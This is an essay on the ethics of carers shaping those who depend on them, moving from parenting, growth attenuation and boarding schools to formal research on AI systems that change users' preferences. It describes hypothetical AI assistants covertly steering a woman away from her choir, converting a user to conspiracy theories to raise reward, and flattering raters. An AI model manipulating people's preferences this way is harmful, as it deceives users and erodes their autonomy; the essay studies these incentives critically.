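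A hedonist should approve if the change gave her a more pleasant life overall. A simple desire theorist should approve of her present life because she has what she now wants, though how much her earlier wants should count is a separate problem. Someone who counts only informed desires would want to know whether she would still prefer the quiet life after learning how the AI had encouraged it. She can remember the choir, so she has a better basis for comparison than an indoor cat, unless the AI has also influenced how she remembers it. An objective list theorist would weigh the friendships and achievements she has given up against whatever she has gained, and might conclude that she is worse off even though she is sincerely glad.

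Elster would be troubled that she never noticed the change, but he would have less reason to object if she had asked the AI to help her become calmer. Khader probably wouldn't consider her preference suspect, because Khader was concerned with serious deprivation, and a healthy, secure person who likes quiet evenings has not fallen below basic flourishing. For Bruckner, her preference is a good reason to stay at home if she endorses it. That may be true whatever the AI did, but she could still have a complaint about how she came to have the preference.

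Rollin wrote about animals, but his rule, applied to her, would allow the change if her welfare was no lower afterward than before. Monsó and Hintze's argument may be a reason to look at what she can still feel. If she can no longer get angry, she has lost one of the things that would make her object to the AI's next suggestion. Under Palmer's distinction, she may have a complaint that the pug lacks, because she existed before the change and could have gone on singing.

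Donaldson and Kymlicka's approach would mean asking whether a person who depends on an AI has any real say in how it treats her. Francione's objection to ownership would apply only if the AI's power over her resembled an owner's. Neither test depends on how contented she is.

Her approval is still evidence, and she could strengthen that evidence by going back to the choir for a few months. If she enjoys the singing and still prefers her evenings at home, the AI has probably not done her much harm. If she finds the rehearsals unbearable, the result is harder to interpret, because she may have outgrown the choir or the AI may have left her unable to enjoy it.

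## When may human carers shape those who depend on them?

Parents do much of what the imagined AI did to the woman in the choir. They praise a daughter for sharing, suggest a book when she is bored and discourage fights with her brother, and over fifteen years this changes what she wants. Hardly anyone thinks this is wrong, but *Special Agents*, a paper on parental authority, points out that the same relationship between two adults would count as paternalistic oppression. (Paternalism means overriding or steering someone's choices for that person's own good.) What makes it acceptable for parents?

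Human carers can't escape the problem by staying neutral. Raising children seems to require shaping their values, although people generally distrust anyone who imposes an idea of the good life on others. Ebels-Duggan, in *Featured Philosop-her*, calls this the liberal dilemma of childrearing. Parents can't solve it by encouraging only the wants that are really the child's own, because, as *Freedom and Influence in Formative Education* argues, nobody can separate these from the wants her education has given her. If a woman learned to love music from her father, for example, that love is still her own.

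### Raising someone who can decide

The psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks moral and political theory has trouble with care because it usually starts from independent adults who bargain with each other. She explains in *Caregiving in Philosophy, Biology & Political Economy* (2023) that a carer almost by definition has abilities or resources that the other person lacks. A parent's task is to turn a creature that can't make its own decisions into one that can. Good teachers and therapists do something similar when they help people form desires that may be very different from the teacher's or therapist's own.

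This explains why parents may do things to a child that they may not do to a neighbour. It also distinguishes parents from pet owners, who don't expect a dog to grow up and leave. Anyone who, like Hinton, wants AI to care for people as a mother does has to say which of these relationships it would resemble.

Some people will never become independent, and others are losing their independence. Gopnik gives the example of a husband looking after a wife with Alzheimer's disease. He has to take responsibility for her while respecting the autonomy she has left. In an interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, Gopnik describes care as helping someone with fewer resources achieve their own goals. The husband can do this because he remembers what his wife wanted before she fell ill. The parents of a newborn have no earlier goals to go by, and some of the goals they later help the child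 achieve will have come from them.

### The right to an open future

In *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980), the philosopher Joel Feinberg proposed a limit on what parents may do. Adults have rights that a small child can't yet use, such as the right to choose a religion. Feinberg thought that others must hold these rights in trust for the child, because they can violate the rights before the child is able to use them. For example, a two-month-old baby can't walk down the street, but someone who cut off the baby's legs would already have violated the baby's right to walk there later.

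Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, finds this example misleading because cutting off a baby's legs violates a right the baby already has. He also asks how open the future must be. Forbidding parents to close any option would have implausible results. A father would wrong his daughter by declining to have her baptised into a sect that accepts only people baptised as infants, and a mother would wrong her son by taking a better job in another city, where his new school has no music lessons. A more sensible view is that children need a reasonable range of options, but Feinberg's argument doesn't show what range is reasonable. Millum (2025), in *No right to an open future*, concludes that people should argue directly from children's interests and their other rights.

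A larger gap for the present question is that the right protects a person's options, while reshaping can change what she wants. Millum points out that adults have no right to stop others from influencing their preferences. If you explain to a man how heavy drinking raises his risk of cancer, and he loses his taste for whisky, you have done nothing wrong. Hypnotising him without his consent to get the same result would be wrong because of the method. A child's right derived from adult rights therefore can't forbid parents to shape her preferences either. An AI could fully respect such a right and still leave a person with every option open and no wish to take most of them. In the earlier example, the woman is still free to go to the weekly choir, but she no longer wants to.

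### Accepting children and designing them

The philosopher Michael Sandel is more concerned with the parents' attitude. In *The Case against Perfection*, his 2004 essay against genetic enhancement, he borrows the theologian William F. May's distinction between accepting love, which affirms the child as she is, and transforming love, which seeks her well-being. May thought each needed the other, because transforming love alone "badgers and finally rejects" the child, while accepting love alone slides into indulgence and then neglect. Pug owners who found their dogs' snoring charming may have been too accepting in this sense.

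Sandel objects to parents choosing a child's traits, though not to curing illness or developing her talents. He thinks choosing traits expresses a drive for mastery and makes parents lose what May calls "openness to the unbidden", the ability to welcome a child they did not design. The philosopher Bonnie Steinbock, quoted in a textbook reprint of Sandel's essay, replied in 2008 that his objection is really to a style of parenting. She thinks that people should ask which attitudes help children flourish, and that some genetic advantages might improve children's lives.

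Steinbock seems right that Sandel's complaint about the drive for mastery applies beyond genetics. That makes it more useful here, because an AI could have the same drive and act on it through advice and praise alone. But a fault in the carer's attitude doesn't show that the dependent is worse off, since overbearing parents sometimes raise happy children.

In *The Debate on the Ethical Self-Understanding of the Species*, part of his book *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues that children can challenge their upbringing because it works through communication, even if they can't yet follow the reasons. Suppose a father pushes his daughter to become a violinist. She can argue with him, refuse to practise, or work out as an adult why she has always hated the violin. If her parents had instead altered her genes to give her musical talent, she could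 resent their intention but never undo the alteration. Children also normally outgrow their dependence on their parents, but a designed person can never change places with the designer.

Habermas worries about what happens if the daughter doesn't make the talent her own. He accepts that she might gladly do so, and he doesn't assume that genes fix a person's life. He makes an exception for genetic changes that prevent extreme evils, such as severe hereditary disease, because a doctor can reasonably presume that the future patient would consent.

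Herissone-Kelly (2012), in *Habermas, Human Agency, and Human Genetic Enhancement*, sets out two replies to Habermas. John Harris, a British bioethicist, says parents and teachers influence us so much that if influence destroyed autonomy, nobody would have any. Sandel says people never choose their own genes, so parents who choose a child's genes don't take that choice from the child. Herissone-Kelly still thinks Habermas has noticed something important. Herissone-Kelly imagines having his own genes altered so that he could train to run a four-minute mile, and feels that in an important sense he would not be the one who ran it. He admits that this intuition needs an argument. McConnell (2010), in *Genetic intervention and the parent-child relationship*, thinks objections like Habermas's resonate with many people but fail.

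Harris's reply weakens the contrast between genes and upbringing, since a childhood of being frightened or belittled can also be very hard to undo. But Habermas's standard, whether the person can discover the influence and answer back, can apply to any kind of influence. An AI's advice consists of words, so in principle people can argue with it. The woman in the choir could have challenged any single suggestion to stay at home, but she could not challenge the fifteen-year pattern because she never noticed it.

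The philosopher Julian Savulescu takes nearly the opposite view to Sandel's, and argued in 2001 that parents should select the best child they can. Savulescu and Kahane (2009), in *The moral obligation to create children with the best chance*, say that couples have "a significant moral reason" to select the child who can expect the most well-being. Their principle doesn't favour children for being normal. Sparrow (2007), in *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics*, objects that Savulescu's 2001 argument confuses having some reason to want the best for one's children with having an obligation to produce the best child possible.

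Savulescu's principle would probably appeal to most people if one of two embryos were likely to develop a painful disease, but it is harder to apply to temperament. If a couple asked an AI which embryo would enjoy more well-being, the answer would depend on the AI's model of flourishing, and a hedonist AI might recommend the more placid child nearly every time. Small choices could add up, as they did with dogs' muzzles. If millions of couples took similar advice, people could become steadily more placid even though no couple had wanted a large change.

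### The Ashley treatment

Some parents have permanently changed a child's body so that they could keep caring for her. *Attenuating Growth in Children With Profound Developmental Disability* (Gunther and Diekema, 2006) describes a six-year-old girl, later known to the public as Ashley. She couldn't sit up, walk or talk, and she was fed through a tube. Her doctors expected no significant improvement. She smiled and made sounds when people showed her affection, and her family loved her. When she showed signs of early puberty and began to grow faster, her parents feared they would eventually be unable to look after her at home.

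After a Seattle hospital's ethics committee agreed to their request, surgeons removed her uterus and doctors gave her high doses of oestrogen through the skin. Such doses slow growth and make the growth plates in the bones mature early, after which the bones can't lengthen. A little over a year later she had nearly stopped growing. Surgeons also removed her breast buds, as a precaution against breast cancer that ran in the family, according to Patient Care Online's *Disabled Child's Parents Defend Growth Retarding Therapy*. Gunther and Diekema estimated that a boy of average size who started the hormones at five might end up as much as 60 centimetres shorter and more than 45 kilograms lighter than he would otherwise have been.

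Gunther and Diekema argue that this benefits the child as well as her parents. People will move a smaller child more often, giving her more company and stimulation and fewer medical complications. Her parents can lift her in their arms instead of using a hoist, take her on more outings and perhaps keep her at home for longer. They also argue that being short would be only a small disadvantage to her, because height mainly helps people in work, romance and other parts of adult life that she would never experience.

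Two other doctors, Jeffrey Brosco and Chris Feudtner, opposed the practice in the same issue of the journal. According to Relias Media's *Hysterectomy and growth attenuation*, they asked whether it would make care at home easier, whether people might abuse it, and whether it was the right response to how hard it is to care for such children. A law article, *Growth Interrupted*, argues that a court should review every request and should rarely, if ever, find the treatment to be in the child's best interests.

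The American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities still opposes growth attenuation. Its May 2026 statement, *Growth Attenuation*, calls the treatment a medical answer to a social problem and warns that people can badly underestimate the mental abilities of children with severe physical impairments. It also cites an investigation that concluded Ashley's treatment broke Washington state law because nobody had sought a court order.

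Some members of the public accused the parents of mutilating their daughter for their own convenience. This seems unfair, because someone who depends on others to lift her has an interest in being easy to lift. But the strength of that interest depends on what other help the family can get. With better equipment and paid assistance, she might go out just as often at full adult size. The AAIDD knows of no study that has followed treated children to see whether they do better, although doctors have reportedly continued to use the treatment. The treatment changes the body permanently, and without such studies its claimed benefits are plausible guesses.

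### Schools that meant to save children

Governments have tried to reshape children by taking them from their families, and described this as kindness. The United States ran or supported boarding schools for Native American children from 1819 to 1969. In an investigation completed in 2024, the US Department of the Interior counted 417 schools and confirmed that at least 973 children had died while attending them. Staff cut the children's hair, gave them English names and tried to stop them from speaking their own languages. In Canada, which had a similar system, the Truth and Reconciliation Commission reported in 2015 that at least 150,000 children had passed through residential schools, and called the policy behind the schools "cultural genocide".

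Many of the people responsible thought they were helping. Richard Henry Pratt, the army officer who founded the Carlisle school in Pennsylvania, said in 1892 that the aim was to "kill the Indian in him, and save the man". He believed that Native children could do anything white children could, which many of his contemporaries denied. But the Interior Department found that the government used assimilation to help it take Native land. So the system combined sincere care with exploitation, and the talk of care made the exploitation easier to defend.

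The philosopher Uma Narayan found the same pattern in colonial rule more widely. In *Colonialism and Its Others* (1995), she writes that colonisers described the people they ruled as childlike and in need of guidance, and many sincerely believed they had a duty to provide it. She warns that the language of care can justify domination when the powerful decide what the weak are like and what they need. Colonised people also used the language of rights to resist. Its advantage is that a person claiming a right doesn't first have to persuade the ruler that she needs what she is asking for.

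Narayan's warning also applies to the comparison between AI and parents. Parents may override a two-year-old because she can't judge traffic, but colonial officials treated competent adults like young children. A much more capable AI might think the gap between its judgement and an adult's was as large as the gap between a parent's and a two-year-old's. It might be right about that in some matters, such as medicine, but that wouldn't mean it knew better how the adult should live.

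### Lewis's conditioners

In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), the Christian writer C. S. Lewis imagines carers with far more power than a school has. Eugenics and scientific education let one generation make its descendants whatever it pleases, and Lewis calls the few people who would decide "the conditioners". Parents and teachers had always tried to shape the young, but Lewis was glad that earlier theorists such as Plato and Locke had lacked the power to succeed completely.

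Lewis also thought that earlier teachers were bound by a moral standard they had not invented. He compares a Roman father who believes it is noble to die for one's country, and teaches his son to believe it too, to an old bird teaching a young one to fly. A father who teaches this without believing it, because such sons are useful, is more like a poultry-keeper, who shapes birds "for purposes of which the birds know nothing". The conditioners would see conscience itself as something to manufacture, so no moral standard could guide them in choosing what kind to produce. Lewis concluded that without a belief in objective values, all such rule is tyranny.

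The philosopher Joe Carlsmith disagrees in *On the abolition of man*, an essay about who should shape the values of the future if AI makes this much easier. In his example, you can create one of two people: Alice, who wants only to make paper clips, or Bob, who loves joy and will be glad to be alive. Carlsmith argues that choosing Bob doesn't make him a slave. Bob thinks and chooses for himself, and he is as free as he would have been if chance had given him the same values. Breaking into Alice's house and altering her brain to make her like Bob would be very different, because Alice already exists and doesn't want it.

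When someone tries to change people who already exist, Carlsmith thinks it matters whether those people consent, understand what they are agreeing to and can refuse. He also thinks the method matters, and is happy for someone to try to change his moral views with a thought experiment but not by adjusting his neurons. People can follow these norms whether or not objective values exist, and the existence of such values wouldn't make it acceptable to brainwash everyone into accepting them.

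Carlsmith admits that this leaves hard cases. A young child has no settled outlook for a parent to consult, so the parent has to create part of it. Choosing who will exist can also be tyrannical, as when a dictator fills the future with happy, loyal copies of himself. Every copy might be as free as Bob and glad to be alive, so Bob's freedom isn't enough to show that his creator acted well. Carlsmith also remarks that poultry-keepers don't usually love their poultry. The pet owner is a harder case for Lewis, because an owner can love a dog, want it to do well and still shape it for reasons the dog will never know.

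### Four tests and where they fail

One test these cases suggest is whether the carer aims to make the dependent person independent. Most parents pass, but some of the boarding schools might too, since they trained pupils to earn a living in white society. The test gives no guidance about Ashley or a person with advanced dementia, who can't become independent but can still be treated well or badly. An adult who starts to rely on an AI is already independent, so the AI couldn't excuse its influence by promising independence later.

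A carer could instead ask whether the dependent will later approve. Adults are often grateful that someone made them learn to read. But a powerful enough carer can produce the approval along with the change, as in *Brave New World*. This can also happen without any plan, as when deprived people adapt their preferences to their circumstances. Habermas's exception avoids this problem because it depends on what almost anyone would consent to. It would allow a carer to prevent an agonising disease, but it doesn't settle how sociable or ambitious a person should be.

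One difference between a family argument and a genetic programme is that the person being shaped can object to the first. However, good parents carry on when small children object to vaccinations or to having their teeth brushed. Objections also achieve nothing if the carer can ignore them. When Native families refused to send their children to the boarding schools, Congress allowed officials in 1893 to withhold food rations from them. A subtler carer might avoid refusals by first making people more agreeable.

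Lewis's example of the old birds suggests that carers should live by the standard they teach. This test would rule out a cynical father or a ruler who prescribes contentment only for others, but not a devout boarding-school teacher who prayed the same prayers and obeyed the same commandments as the pupils. The test is also hard to apply between very different creatures. An owner who stays indoors all day hasn't shown that this is a good life for a cat, and an AI that doesn't eat, age or have children couldn't show people by example how to live.

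A carer that had to pass all the tests would do less harm than one that had to pass only the easiest. The boarding schools would fail because they overrode families' objections, and the dictator would fail if his rules applied only to the copies. But none of the tests covers how much power the carer has, and ordinary upbringing may be tolerable partly because parents have so little. Religious parents sometimes raise atheists. Friends, teachers and grandparents influence children in other ways, and neighbouring families have different ideas about what a good child is like. An AI that advised every family on the street could remove much of that variety, even if each family was free to ignore its advice.

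## Which preferences should a carer serve if it can change them?

The woman in the choir once wanted to sing and learn Portuguese, and fifteen years later she wanted quiet evenings at home. Suppose the AI had no view about how she should live and tried only to give her what she wanted. It would still have had to choose between her earlier wants and her later ones, and its own behaviour affected the later ones.

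Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a more everyday case. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. If its designers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than reminding her to eat vegetables. Alice ends up truly content with her diet, though this outcome might have horrified her when she gave the first instructions.

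### Preferences that can change

Researchers often describe an AI's choices with a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of a series of decisions. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the AI can take, the probability of each next state after the AI acts, and a reward function that gives every step a score. For an AI that controls the heating in a house, the states are temperatures, the actions are turning the boiler on or off, and the score might be high when the rooms are warm and the gas bill is low. A policy is a plan for what to do in every state. The best policy has the highest expected total score over a certain number of steps, called the horizon.

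If the score stands for what a person wants, those wants are fixed in the model. Carroll and colleagues instead let a person have any of several reward functions, and the AI's actions affect which one the person has next. Each reward function reflects everything that affects the person's judgement at the time, including preferences, beliefs and moods. The function can also score situations in which the person would judge differently, just as someone sober can have a view about what should happen when they are drunk.

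Carroll and colleagues judge whether an AI has influenced someone by asking how the person's preferences would have developed if the AI had done nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that scores best under it makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would have in that case. The change may be an unintended side effect, as the mismatch between pugs' muzzles and palates was for breeders.

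A situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. If there is a policy that is best according to all of them, the AI can follow it. Otherwise, somebody has to decide which preferences count.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, an AI can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, or leave him alone, in which case he is his ordinary self at the next step. Ordinary Bob gives a score of −100 to any step at which the AI shows him conspiracy theories and 10 to any step at which it doesn't. Bob the conspiracy theorist gives 100 to steps at which the AI shows him the theories and −100 to steps at which it doesn't. The situation is normatively ambiguous because the AI should never show him the theories by ordinary Bob's standards but always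 should by the conspiracy theorist's.

Scoring each step by the preferences Bob has at that step can lead an AI to change those preferences, though the rule seems natural because he is the one living through the step. Suppose he starts as his ordinary self. With a horizon of one step, showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 and leaving him alone scores 10, so the AI leaves him alone. With two steps, leaving him alone scores 20. Showing him the theories twice scores −100 + 100 = 0, because he likes them by the second step, so the AI still leaves him alone. With three steps, leaving him alone scores 30, but showing him the theories every time scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the AI turns him into a conspiracy theorist.

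| Horizon | Always leave Bob alone | Always show him the theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

Mixing the two actions never does better than the best of these plans. Bob's objection counts against changing him only once, and the AI makes up for it by satisfying the preferences he has afterwards.

Adding the scores can show that Bob is better off only if the two Bobs use the same scale. Another objection is that ordinary Bob should have given the first step a much lower score if it would lead to years as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues answer that the other Bob could then raise his own scores to outweigh the change, and the adjustments would never end.

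In another of their examples, the AI changes a man even though he would oppose it both before and after. His original self gives 5 to a step at which the AI leaves him alone and 0 to one at which it influences him. His influenced self gives them 25 and 20. Over three steps, leaving him alone scores 15, whereas influencing him twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The second total is higher because the influenced man gives everything a higher score. A carer that followed this rule would have a reason to make its dependents easy to please, whether or not they wanted that.

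Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result. They consider a person with two possible sets of preferences, in a world with finitely many states and no element of chance, where the change from one set to the other is permanent. Suppose some policy earns a higher average score per step after the change than any policy could earn without it. Then, if the score is added up over enough steps, every best-scoring policy changes the person. This is because making the change loses a fixed number of points, while the advantage grows with every step. If the change loses 1,000 points and then gains one point a day, it makes up the loss in under three years.

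The theorem doesn't specify how long the horizon has to be, and it gives distant steps as much weight as near ones. If designers gave later steps less weight, a small advantage might never make up for a large loss. But people would presumably want a carer to consider the rest of their lives, which is a long horizon.

Making the AI short-sighted doesn't solve the problem either. A system that looks only one step ahead will recommend a misleading headline, because the reader clicks on it now and loses trust in the system later. YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid such clickbait. But a longer horizon can also lead a system to influence people more slowly, such as by encouraging addiction.

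### What someone wanted at the start

An AI could instead judge every outcome by the person's initial preferences. It would then leave ordinary Bob alone. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist at the start, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he later stopped believing them by chance, it would convert him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every year about his preferences might not help, because once locked in he would ask for more conspiracy theories.

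Scoring an AI by a person's initial preferences doesn't even guarantee that it will leave those preferences alone. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry. When he finds that he hates it, the AI keeps him at it, because only his initial preferences count.

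Parfit asked whether a past desire gives you any reason to act now. He imagined that when he was young he wanted most to be a poet, and that he no longer wants this. Many desires depend on your still having them later, as when you want to swim tomorrow only if you still feel like it then. But the young man wanted to be a poet whether or not he would later want to be one. Few people think the older man has to write poems, yet if fulfilling desires is what matters, it is hard to explain why his earlier desire no longer gives him a reason to.

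Parfit's distinction helps judge what happened to the woman in the choir. Her wish to learn Portuguese was probably conditional, so now that she has lost interest, it gives nobody a reason to make her study. But if she had also wished that nobody would quietly change what she cared about, that wish was surely meant to hold even if she later stopped minding. A carer could therefore let most of her old desires lapse and still respect her old wishes about how she might change. Carroll and colleagues' model can represent such wishes only indirectly, which they list as a limitation.

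### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including those already described. In the table, θ (theta) stands for a set of preferences. The person starts with θ₀, has θₜ at step t, and ends with θₙ after n steps. The score for step t under preferences θ is r(θ, t), and Σ means the sum over all steps. The AI maximises the expected value of the result.

| Objective | Formula | Appeal | Failure |
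|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ r(θₜ, t) | The person living through a moment judges it | Rewards turning people into ones who give higher scores |
| Final reward | Σ r(θₙ, t) | People often judge better in hindsight | Ignores every earlier self, so the AI converts Bob even with a horizon of one |
| Initial reward | Σ r(θ₀, t) | The AI seems to gain nothing by changing preferences | Can lock Bob in, and pushes the poet into a life he hates |
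| Natural shifts reward | Σ of r(θ, t) averaged over the preferences the person would probably have at step t if the AI did nothing | People can change as they would have anyway | Gives up on helping people change for the better, and still pushes the poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ r(θₜ, t), using only policies that leave the development of preferences unaffected | Rules out influence altogether | Often leaves the AI nothing useful to do |
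| Myopic reward | r(θₜ, t), one step at a time | The AI can't plan to profit from later preferences | Still chooses clickbait, and is less capable |
| Privileged reward | Σ r(θ*, t), where θ* is one chosen standard | If one standard is right, the AI should use it | Somebody has to choose the standard, and the AI may still move people away from it |
| ParetoUD | A policy that every possible θ rates at least as high as inaction, and that no other such policy improves on for one θ without being worse for another | No possible self loses | Inaction may be the only policy that qualifies |

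Some existing systems roughly fit these descriptions. A recommender system that learns to maximise clicks over time resembles real-time reward. The usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings resembles final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it, when flattery or a confident tone has already influenced them. How much such systems change people in practice is a separate, empirical question.

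Better mathematics alone probably can't pick the right objective. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone when an AI personal trainer could nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge −100 and being left alone 10. Once she has energy, she rates them 100 and −100. These numbers are the same as Bob's, yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob. No formula that uses only the numbers can treat the two cases differently. People must be responding to something else, perhaps that the conspiracy theories are false or that Diana signed up for a trainer. Designers could add such facts to the model, but they would first have to know which facts matter.

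### A veto for every possible self

The last objective in the table comes closest to a guarantee. It requires that every set of preferences the person could come to have rate the AI's policy at least as high as doing nothing. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor as a cook and Taylor as a teacher would disagree about which career is better, but both would agree with the present Taylor that staying undecided is worst. The AI may therefore encourage either career. With Bob and Diana, however, it may do nothing at all.

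The rule becomes stricter as the AI becomes more powerful. Suppose an AI could make a sick woman want to stay ill. The rule would forbid the AI from curing her, even though she wants the cure and the AI would never have changed her mind, because the self it could create would prefer the AI to do nothing.

The rule also becomes weaker as the person becomes more dependent. If the owner of an indoor cat does nothing, the cat starves. Whatever preferences the cat might develop, it would presumably prefer living in a small apartment to starving, so confinement passes when compared with doing nothing. If people came to rely on an AI for food, medicine and company, almost anything it did would pass the same test. It would be fairer to compare its actions with other ways of looking after them, but then somebody has to choose the alternatives.

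### The carer's own standard

A carer that acts on its own model of flourishing is maximising a privileged reward. Its standard, θ*, doesn't have to match anything the dependent has ever wanted. For an owner who keeps a cat indoors for the cat's own good, the standard might be a long and safe life. The cat's crying at the door then matters only if it counts under that standard. If an AI's standard ranked calm lives highest, making people calmer would be part of its best policy, and it would treat their objections as agitation to reduce.

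Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with this objective if the standard leads to good behaviour, but finding a standard that does so everywhere is very hard. Serving a standard doesn't guarantee that people will come to share it. For example, a carer that valued safety might protect people so much that they came to despise safety.

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more respectful standard, coherent extrapolated volition. An AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wish they were. Yudkowsky meant this for humanity as a whole, but it can also apply to one person. The standard then comes from the person's own values, though the AI has to work out what those values would become.

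This helps Bob. If he believes the conspiracy theories because he has his facts wrong, a better-informed Bob would give them up, whichever version of Bob the AI started from. It helps the woman in the choir less. She could know everything relevant and still prefer singing at 30 and quiet evenings at 45. The person she wishes she were may also have changed from someone livelier to someone calmer, partly because of the AI. The AI could start from the wishes she had before it met her, but then it would need to tell which of her later changes were real growth.

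Nobody can become their ideal self to check what that self would want. Carroll and colleagues mention the philosopher Roderick Firth, who held that an ideal judge of this kind would have to be omniscient. A carer could therefore mistake its own standard for what its dependents would want if they were wiser, as colonial officials often did with the people they ruled.

### Choosing for a different self

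People face a similar difficulty when they choose for themselves. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences, such as having a first child, that you can't fully imagine beforehand and that change what you care about. Your present preferences leave out what you would care about as a parent, but the preferences you would have as a parent are a result of the decision you are trying to judge. Paul concludes that you can't make such a choice rationally in the usual way, by predicting how much you will value each outcome.

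An AI with records of millions of parents could predict how satisfied you would be as a parent, which removes some of the ignorance. But that prediction wouldn't settle whether a changed person's satisfaction is a good reason to change them. Paul's examples also count against a carer that never lets anyone change, because it would prevent some of the experiences people value most.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew thinks you can still choose rationally. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he proposes taking a weighted average of how your past, present and future selves would value each outcome. Suppose an AI applied this to Bob and had to either leave him alone or convert him, for good. If it leaves him alone, all his selves give each step 10. If it converts him, his earlier self gives each step −100 and his later self gives it 100. With equal weights, converting him averages 0, which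 is less than 10, so the AI should leave him alone. If the earlier self has a weight of 0.4, converting him averages 20, so the AI should convert him. The two options tie when the earlier self's weight is 0.45.

Weighting each self by the years it lives would therefore favour converting people young. A man converted at 30 who lives to 80 spends only 37.5% of his life as his earlier self. A carer could give less weight to a self it had deliberately produced, but would then need a separate account of which changes are acceptable. Carroll and colleagues also raise the possibility that Bob's present scores already include how much he cares about being a happy conspiracy theorist later. Pettigrew was also writing about people who choose for themselves, and it is less clear that someone else may set the weights for them.

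Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggested in 2019 that nudging someone is acceptable if it leaves them better off by their own later judgement. Pettigrew replied in 2022 that a nudge can cause the person to approve of it, and proposed that people should approve both before and after. This seems more practical than giving every possible self a veto, because it gives no say to selves that never come to exist. Under this test, the AI could cure the sick woman but not convert Bob. It also could not nudge Diana while she objected, unless her considered view of her whole life differed from what she felt on the sofa. The woman in the choir approved afterwards, but nobody asked her before.

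### Rules about influence

If no set of preferences is the right one to serve, an AI could follow rules about how it may treat people. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate these standards. They accept that an AI can sometimes serve the preferences a person would have with better information, but point out that some changes in values don't correct a mistake, so neither the old nor the new preferences are better informed. They also doubt that averaging over a person's past and future selves is enough, since a person is more than a collection of moments.

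Standards based on roles can account for differences that scores miss. A trainer may nag a client in ways a librarian may not, and a good assistant presumably doesn't steer its user away from a choir without telling her. But people have centuries of experience with trainers and librarians, and very little with an assistant that talks to someone every day for fifteen years. People would have to decide how much such an assistant may change a person, and by then AI might have influenced them.

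Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that the veto rule would probably recommend inaction in most real situations. They regard influence as natural and unavoidable, and try to limit it. Their AI would pursue its best estimate of the person's well-being within five constraints:

- It must limit conflict between the person's short-term wants, goals, identity and deeper values.
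- The person, judging by the preferences they have at the end, must not regret the outcome too much.
- The person's preferences may move only so far from where they would have been under some baseline, such as minimal intervention.
- Factual errors that affect the person's preferences must not be expected to grow.
- The less certain the AI is about what the person wants, the more it must keep their options open.

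The rule about factual errors would protect Bob if the theories are false. The rule about regret would not, because Bob is glad once he has been converted. Final reward has the same weakness. The woman in the choir has less conflict in her life than before, has no regrets, and is free to rejoin the choir, and the AI has told her nothing false. Only the limit on how far her preferences may move could have stopped the AI.

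Kanwal and Tran write this limit as two conditions. At every step, the distance between the preferences the AI is expected to produce and those expected under the baseline must stay below a maximum. The sum of these distances over all steps must also stay within a budget. The maximum limits how far the person can be from the baseline at any time, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a limit on speed. It is therefore better than a speed limit for detecting slow change, much as comparing pugs with the original dogs reveals more change than comparing them with their parents.

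The difficulty is choosing the baseline and the numbers, which Kanwal and Tran leave open. They accept that minimal intervention is a poor baseline for someone with an addiction, and suggest comparing an AI teacher with a human tutor. It is hard to say what the baseline would be for a person whom an AI has looked after since birth. Still, a published limit would be better than an unstated one, because people could argue about whether it was too high.

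### An AI that holds people to their past

An AI can also do harm by keeping people as they were. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a paper from Google DeepMind, model people whose AI assistants learn their values and then pull them back towards what they used to value. Let V be a person's values, M the AI's picture of them, and E the values that best fit the person's social environment. In the simplest version of the model, these change as follows:

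change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

In the paper's model, α is the strength of the AI's influence, w is how readily the person adapts to the environment, and λ is how fast the AI updates its picture. If the environment changes at a steady rate, the person ends up (α + λ) / (λw) steps behind it. With the standard settings (α = λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the lag is 40 steps. It would be 20 without the AI and 120 with an α of 0.5.

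The person may not notice, because the AI's picture of their values is always 10 steps out of date, however strong its influence. People in the model use the AI more when it matches them well, so they keep trusting it while both fall further behind changing conditions. In one simulation of a sudden, extreme change, people under weak AI influence recovered quickly, while those under strong influence remained badly adapted and kept using their assistants. Assistants that updated faster did less harm.

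The model's settings are assumptions rather than measurements. The model also counts fitting in with society as success, so someone who resisted an unjust norm would score poorly. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resistance can be a moral necessity. If society is getting worse, a person may also be better off 40 steps behind it.

The AI in this model has no ideal of its own, but it can be given one by fixing M at the AI's model of flourishing. If the environment's values, E, also stay constant, the person's values settle where the two influences balance, at (αM + wE) / (α + w). With the standard settings, that is two-thirds of the way from the environment's values to the AI's ideal.

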